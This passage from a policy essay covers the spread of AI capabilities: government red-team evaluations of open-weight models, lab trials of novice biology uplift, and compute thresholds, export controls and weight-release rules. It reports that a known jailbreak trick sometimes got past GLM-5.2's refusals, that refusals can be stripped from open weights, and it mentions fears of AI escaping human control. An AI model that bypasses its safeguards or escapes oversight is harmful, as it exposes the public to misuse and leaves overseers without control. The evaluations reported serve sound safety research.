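The comparisons with American models measure what a model can do, not how much of that the public can use, because CAISI and UK AISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. Members of the public can't switch those safeguards off, but anyone can run K3 as it is, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint evaluation. K3 may therefore be more useful to an attacker than its distance from the frontier suggests.

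GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how the tester phrased the request. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyber attacks, even when the tester used a publicly known trick for getting around refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits without a stated malicious purpose.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't measure how much the answers would help someone. CAISI describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who has the weights can remove its refusals.

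The two governments have published less about what these models can do in biology. UK AISI warns against applying its estimate of the lag in cyber ability to other fields. For general ability, CAISI puts GLM-5.2 level with a closed model released six months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The argument from the leaders' advantage is hard to apply to biological weapons, because the harm may depend on a model's absolute level of ability. If a model can guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, it can still do so after better models appear. The evidence is mixed on how much today's models help beginners with such work.

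*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question in a physical laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured marginal risk directly, with internet access as the baseline.

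Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This one-person difference is not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

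The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. Its result therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

Language models did help people get further before they failed. The group that used them had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This could matter outside the trial, where more people might try something if the early stages are easier:

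expected successes = people who try × chance that each succeeds

If models tripled the number of people who try and made each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, expected successes would rise 4.2-fold. The trial measured only the change in each person's chance of success.

Some of the trial's conditions made the work easier than a real attempt would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Other conditions limited how much the models could help. Participants worked only during fixed hours and had four hours of training in using language models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't easily tell when a model's answer is wrong, and that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

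The results were very different for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study was small, with ten people on the written tests and 47 on the programming tasks, but UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that models outperform PhD-level experts on tests of biology and chemistry, including troubleshooting laboratory work.

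Together, the two experiments suggest that missing knowledge is no longer a beginner's main obstacle, but that a lack of practical skill still holds beginners back, at least with models from mid-2025. A trained biologist already has that skill and can spot a model's mistakes, so the results for beginners may understate the danger from experienced people. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matches the general ability of a closed model from December 2025, so anyone can now download a model that is probably stronger than most of those in the trial.

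Closed models may not have been much safer at the time. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. An open-weight model adds little danger if closed models already answer the same questions, but it adds more as companies improve the safeguards on closed models. Better tests would help settle this, since *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management (2026)* describes current misuse evaluations as immature and often opaque.

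### When extra time doesn't help

The leaders' advantage is only useful if they can use it to build a defence. Heim and Pilz accept that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, even against defenders with better models. A new vaccine, for instance, has to be tested, manufactured and given to millions of people. If no defence is possible, a lag of eight months only delays the danger.

Leading developers may also not be the first to encounter every danger. Heim and Pilz give the example of specialised models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host. Such a model could help someone develop a weapon, and might take so little compute to train that a small group could build it before any large company had looked for the danger.

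Even a good defence protects only those who adopt it. A bank can pay for staff to install security fixes within days, while a small water company may run the same software for years without them. Releasing a capable model adds little danger for the bank but a lot for the water company, even though both had the same warning.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available, and may need to slow the spread of the most dangerous ones. Slowing the spread is most justified when an attack needs only a fixed level of ability and defenders have no good response. When defenders can fix the weakness, a delay of a few months may give them enough time to do so.

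### What wider access protects

Limiting a powerful capability to a few holders has its own dangers. In the formula for misuse, each new holder adds risk, but new holders can also make it harder for existing ones to abuse their position. Kryś and colleagues suggest that broad access to AI could prevent people and countries from losing economic and political power, and that cheap, collectively owned models could provide that access.

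The companies behind closed models also decide alone what the models may do. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with the power of social media platforms over public discussion. Users of an open model can change its behaviour to suit another language, culture or purpose. A wider variety of models would also make society less vulnerable to a single fault. The Meltdown and Spectre security flaws, for example, caused widespread problems because so many computers depended on the same Intel and ARM-based processor designs.

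Open models offset concentrated power only to a limited extent, though. A six-month-old model lets a hospital or a small country avoid depending on one supplier, but it may not help much in a direct contest with whoever has the newest model. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will reduce the concentration of power among chip makers and computing companies. Pooled training could in principle do more, but only if contributors had more say over the model than they did in Covenant-72B.

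Privacy is another reason to want wider access. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to an outside company. Running a model on a pooled network is less private, because other people's computers process each request.

Decentralised training may have an advantage in using data that its owners won't hand over. Kryś and colleagues give the examples of private conversations, CCTV recordings and data from cars. Each owner could train a copy of the model locally and send only updates, so the data need not leave the building or the country. Updates can still reveal something about the data unless the network adds protection. The owner of a CCTV recording is also rarely the person in it, so keeping the recording in place doesn't settle whether anyone should train on it.

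People outside the leading companies also need access to study AI. Researchers need a model's weights to examine its inner workings, and to repeat an experiment after a company has withdrawn the model. UK AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research. But weights don't show what data a model was trained on. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers also need that data for work such as tracing a bias to its source, and most developers of open-weight models don't publish it.

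## What governments can still control

Governments that want to slow the spread of a dangerous capability, or at least know who has it, have mostly focused on computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hard to count, but AI chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them. According to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough computing for a frontier model. A developer can also calculate a run's total operations before it starts, when there is no model to test yet.

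Only the largest clusters are hard to hide. A GPT-4-scale training run would draw about 4 megawatts, less than many ordinary data centres do.

### Thresholds in force and proposed

A compute threshold imposes duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of operations. Ord explains that thresholds are appealing because they let regulators single out a few powerful models and leave the great majority alone.

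The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. Article 51 also lets the European Commission designate a model below that threshold if it is equally capable (ai-act-law.eu). California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025).

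*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human ability until someone can show that it is safe. The paper comes from members of the MIRI team that estimated catch-up progress. The costs in the table assume an H100 running at 40% of its top speed and costing $3 an hour.

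| Rule | Training compute | Cost of a run that size | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty proposal | 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP | $20,000 to $2 million | Approval and monitoring |
| Treaty proposal | Above 1e24 | Over $2 million | A ban |
| EU AI Act | Above 1e25 | Over $20 million | Evaluation, risk reduction, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | Above 1e26 | Over $200 million | A public report at release and incident reports; large companies also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments |
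| New York's RAISE Act | Above 1e26 | Over $200 million | Similar duties, with faster incident reports |

The list of European duties comes from The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before that date, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Amendments in July postponed other parts of the Act but kept the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

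The European threshold is in dispute. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to contest the "systemic" label. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, although he expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

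New York weakened its law before its start date of 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version signed in March 2026 dropped a yearly outside audit and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Congress could also override both states' laws, since the White House has urged it to override state rules on AI.

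### How a capability slips under a fixed line

Suppose that a capability first took C operations to train, that the threshold is T, and that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of a each year. The capability falls below the threshold after

t = ln(C / T) / ln(a)

years. GPT-4 took about 2.1e25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and both of the treaty's lines but below the American ones. The table shows when a developer with the best methods could have matched its performance of March 2023 without crossing each line.

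| Line | Methods improve 3x a year | 4x a year | 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 (EU AI Act) | November 2023 | September 2023 | August 2023 |
| 1e24 (treaty ban) | December 2025 | May 2025 | November 2024 |
| 1e22 (treaty monitoring) | Early 2030 | Late 2028 | Mid-2027 |

Actual models followed roughly this course. In June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B nearly matched GPT-4 using less than a third of the European compute threshold. That December, Microsoft's Phi-4 outperformed GPT-4 using slightly less than 1e24 FLOP. Under the treaty, Microsoft would have needed approval for Phi-4, but the ban would not have covered it.

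Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model from August 2025, took about 5e24 FLOP to train. At the 3x a year rate of progress they assume, a permitted run could match it after about a year and a half. At 16x a year, the median in the same team's study of catch-up progress, it would take seven months.

The limit Scher and colleagues propose on unmonitored chips would also become less effective over time. It starts at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If algorithms became 3x more efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and about one after two and a half to give the same protection. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that this is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to prevent consumer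 computers from eventually becoming dangerous. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone saved as much compute as two ordinary years of progress.

A government could instead lower its threshold every year, but cheaper chips and bigger budgets push more developers over the threshold, which is an argument for raising it. If computation per dollar grows 49% a year, a training run of 1e25 FLOP that costs $20 million today will cost about $6 million in three years, and a unit of 36 people would have many more models to evaluate. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold for both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The threshold should rise if the aim is to follow the frontier, but fall if the aim is to contain a particular capability.

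California's legislators chose to regulate frontier models. The text in GovBuddy includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a separate law. But California's threshold of 1e26 FLOP is an unreliable marker of the frontier. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, it would include xAI's Grok 4 and leave out GPT-5, which scored higher on Epoch's capability index. Two of the best open-weight models of early 2026, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fall below the European threshold.

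### What the count leaves out

A distilled model's training compute doesn't include its teacher's, so a small student stays under the threshold however strong its teacher is.

New York's original law covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model. Cooley reports that the amended version dropped this clause. It would have been hard to enforce, because outsiders struggle to prove which teacher model a developer used, as the dispute over Kimi K3 showed. Text written by frontier models is also common on the web, so a broad reading of the clause could have covered almost any new model. But without a clause like it, a developer can acquire part of a frontier model's ability without taking on the duties that the law attaches to frontier models.

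Both states count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards the total. This matters for companies such as xAI, which reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. It matters less for a small group that adds a little reinforcement learning to someone else's open-weight model. To qualify as a frontier developer in California, a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 1e26 FLOP, so such a group appears to fall outside the definition.

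Training-compute thresholds don't count the compute that a model uses to answer questions. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much of it as the company's smallest reasoning model, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do. He considers a second, lower threshold, such as 1e24 FLOP, for models that developers have prepared for long reasoning, but thinks it would make the rule less clear, and clarity is its main advantage. Another option is to test what a model can do when it has plenty of compute for answering. The AI Act allows the Commission to designate models on that basis, while SB 53 doesn't. Ord would still keep compute thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute.

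Companies can also use powerful models internally before anyone outside knows about them. The European threshold requires oversight only once a model is on the market. California goes further by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

### When large runs no longer need large buildings

Pooled training weakens the assumption that a large run needs a large cluster. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that distributed training can weaken rules based on compute, and recommends countering this with whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and memory and compute thresholds for clusters. Epoch AI similarly concludes that pooled projects limit the size of model that regulation can reach where enforcement depends on large data centres.

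No pooled run has come near a compute threshold in force. Covenant-72B used about 1/20 of the European limit and 1/200 of California's. Every large pooled run has had an identifiable organiser, so a legislature could place duties on the organiser as it does on any other developer. If a network ran without an organiser, a regulator could pursue only the contributors.

Heim and Pilz told Transformer that fears about tracking were overstated. A government can follow the chip purchases of a dozen large companies, however many buildings they use. Cloud companies know which customers rent a lot of computing, and linking distant sites with private fibre requires visible construction work. These arguments are strong for distributed training by large companies, but they have little bearing on training by hundreds of strangers on home connections. For that case, the article relies on Ege Erdil, then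 a researcher at Epoch AI, who thought the internet too slow and unreliable for frontier training. The largest internet-trained model the article mentions has 10 billion parameters. Covenant AI has since trained one seven times that size, but frontier runs have grown as well, so his conclusion still holds.

Reinforcement learning could change this because it requires chips to exchange fewer updates, although Erdil called its future highly uncertain. So far it has done little for pooled projects, since INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform no better than its base model. An end to open-weight releases or a network that found paying customers would matter more. A pooled run could then pass 1e25 FLOP before the end of 2028, and European regulators would have to decide who counted as its "provider".

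### Export controls on chips

Low-communication training lets developers use scattered chips, but it needs no fewer chips than training in one place. Kryś and colleagues therefore expected in 2025 that export controls would remain relevant. They suggested that controls could also cover the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of a chip's memory, which would target large-scale training more precisely.

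The formula for a follower's delay gives a rough idea of what controls achieve. If methods and chips together improve sixfold a year, doubling a follower's cost per operation delays it by less than five months. A tenfold increase delays it by about 15 months. Controls that kept a country from buying newer chips would have a growing effect, because its developers would fall a further 49% behind each year in how much computing a dollar buys.

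Controls also limit how many copies of a model a country can run, which may matter more than when it gets the model. But Ord expects this effect to weaken as inference spreads to more companies and sites. Followers also learn to use less compute, as Moonshot did when it came close to GPT-5's score with about one-eleventh as much. The American government says Moonshot also obtained restricted chips despite the controls.

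Export controls can delay a rival state or its largest companies by months, perhaps more than a year. They do almost nothing to slow a small group, which can rent a few chips or download a model someone else trained.

### Checks on cloud customers

Most groups without their own cluster have to rent one, so cloud companies are well placed to notice them. A "know your customer" rule, like those for banks, would require providers to verify who rents large amounts of computing and perhaps what they use it for. Providers already collect data on their customers' usage and network traffic. Each provider sees only the part of a customer's work that it hosts, so Transformer suggests that providers could share this data through a government programme.

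The checks would catch large jobs more reliably than dangerous ones. Renting the computing for a run that matched GPT-4 in 2026 would cost around $680,000, and a provider can reasonably ask questions about an order that size. Distilling a teacher model's reasoning into an open-weight model needs only about $1,600 of computing. If providers had to investigate every order that small, they would end up questioning many ordinary businesses and students.

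Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and on monitoring what customers run was advancing too slowly. Identity checks on large orders still seem worthwhile, because they cost little, make later investigations easier and don't affect small users. Asking providers to inspect what customers run is harder to justify, because it would expose private data and might still miss a short fine-tuning run.

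### Registering chips

A register would record who owns AI chips and where they are. Scher and colleagues want one that includes chips already sold, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if far more new chips are soon produced. They doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Governments would find the chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access, because the technology for checking a chip's work remotely is at an early stage.

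New chips are relatively easy to control because so few companies make them. Existing chips are much harder to control because millions are spread across many data centres. The treaty would not cover people with a few gaming cards, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable.

They accept that monitoring could leak sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments, but argue that the present race could concentrate far more power, in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That argument depends on their view that superhuman AI could arrive soon. A government mainly worried about misuse by small groups has less reason to accept such an intrusive system. It could start by recording sales of data-centre chips, which would show where the large clusters are without sending inspectors into every building.

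### Access to frontier models

A developer can keep a dangerous capability from spreading for a while by choosing who can use its model. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to vetted partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the company wanted to reduce misuse and give cyber defenders time to adapt. Restricted access also protects against distillation, which requires answers from the original model.

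If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of 3 to 6, blocking it entirely would set the follower back by 7 to 12 months under the delay formula. The actual delay would be smaller, since followers could still learn from older closed models or from open-weight ones. Companies can also ban suspicious accounts, hide full reasoning traces and share warnings about known copiers. The American agencies' September advisory on distillation shows that governments are willing to help identify those copiers. But no company can block all copying while it sells answers to millions of customers.

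Vetting reduces the company's revenue and leaves it to decide alone who counts as a defender. A large bank may get access while a small hospital that runs the same software doesn't. Governments could reduce this problem by helping to choose the partners and requiring that they include the people who maintain essential software. With that change, restricted access is one of the more promising measures, because it delays attackers while helping defenders.

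### Rules on releasing weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities faster than any other route, and nobody can reverse it. If the Commission restricts a model's access to the European market, copies that people have already downloaded will still work, so any rule has to apply before release.

California's law applies at the right moment but requires little of developers. It defines deployment as making a model available for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights. A developer must publish its report by the time it deploys the model but doesn't need anyone's permission. The clause that New York dropped would have let the state object to an especially dangerous release, though it would have been difficult to decide in advance what counts as an unreasonable risk.

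A general ban on publishing model weights would harm research, privacy and competition, and its benefit would depend on other countries doing the same. The four leading open-weight developers of early 2026 were all Chinese, so American or European rules alone would hardly change what people can download. A narrower rule would require developers to test their strongest models before publishing the weights, and to delay publication if the tests found a serious new ability in cyber attacks or biology. The delay could end once defenders had fixed the weaknesses. This rule would also need Chinese participation to have much effect, but China's government has some reason to agree because it has its own hospitals and power stations to protect.

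### Slowing the spread or preparing for it

In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". People who hold this view would use the buffer to prepare, for example by fixing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning for outages. Like Toner, Kryś and colleagues call for more research on societal resilience. The strongest reason to agree with them is that costs keep falling. A government that tries to contain a fixed capability therefore has to monitor more people and smaller machines every year, eventually including ordinary computers.

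Scher and colleagues reply that resilience is a worthy aim but probably not enough. They expect at least one future technology, possibly biological weapons, to be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually succeeds, they say, attackers may have an advantage until every important system is protected. They also want to act before a dangerous model exists, because controlling its use would be more invasive than preventing its training. But their plan needs near-universal cooperation. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they acknowledge that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist.

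Part of the disagreement is about which danger comes first. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that an AI system will escape human control, and patching software would not prepare society for that. For misuse by people, the two approaches can work together. Open-weight models trail the leading models by roughly four to seven months in cyber ability, so a measure that delays them by another five months could nearly double the time available to patch software. The delay helps little if nobody uses it, but governments have more control over how the time is used than over the pace of algorithmic progress abroad.

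Compute thresholds can also help governments prepare, even though they cannot contain a capability for long. The developer that first reaches a dangerous general capability will usually have used a training run large enough to exceed the threshold. If it has to report what it finds, the government learns of the danger at the start of the buffer. California's quarterly summaries could serve this purpose, provided that someone in the state government reads them and warns the people who have to act.
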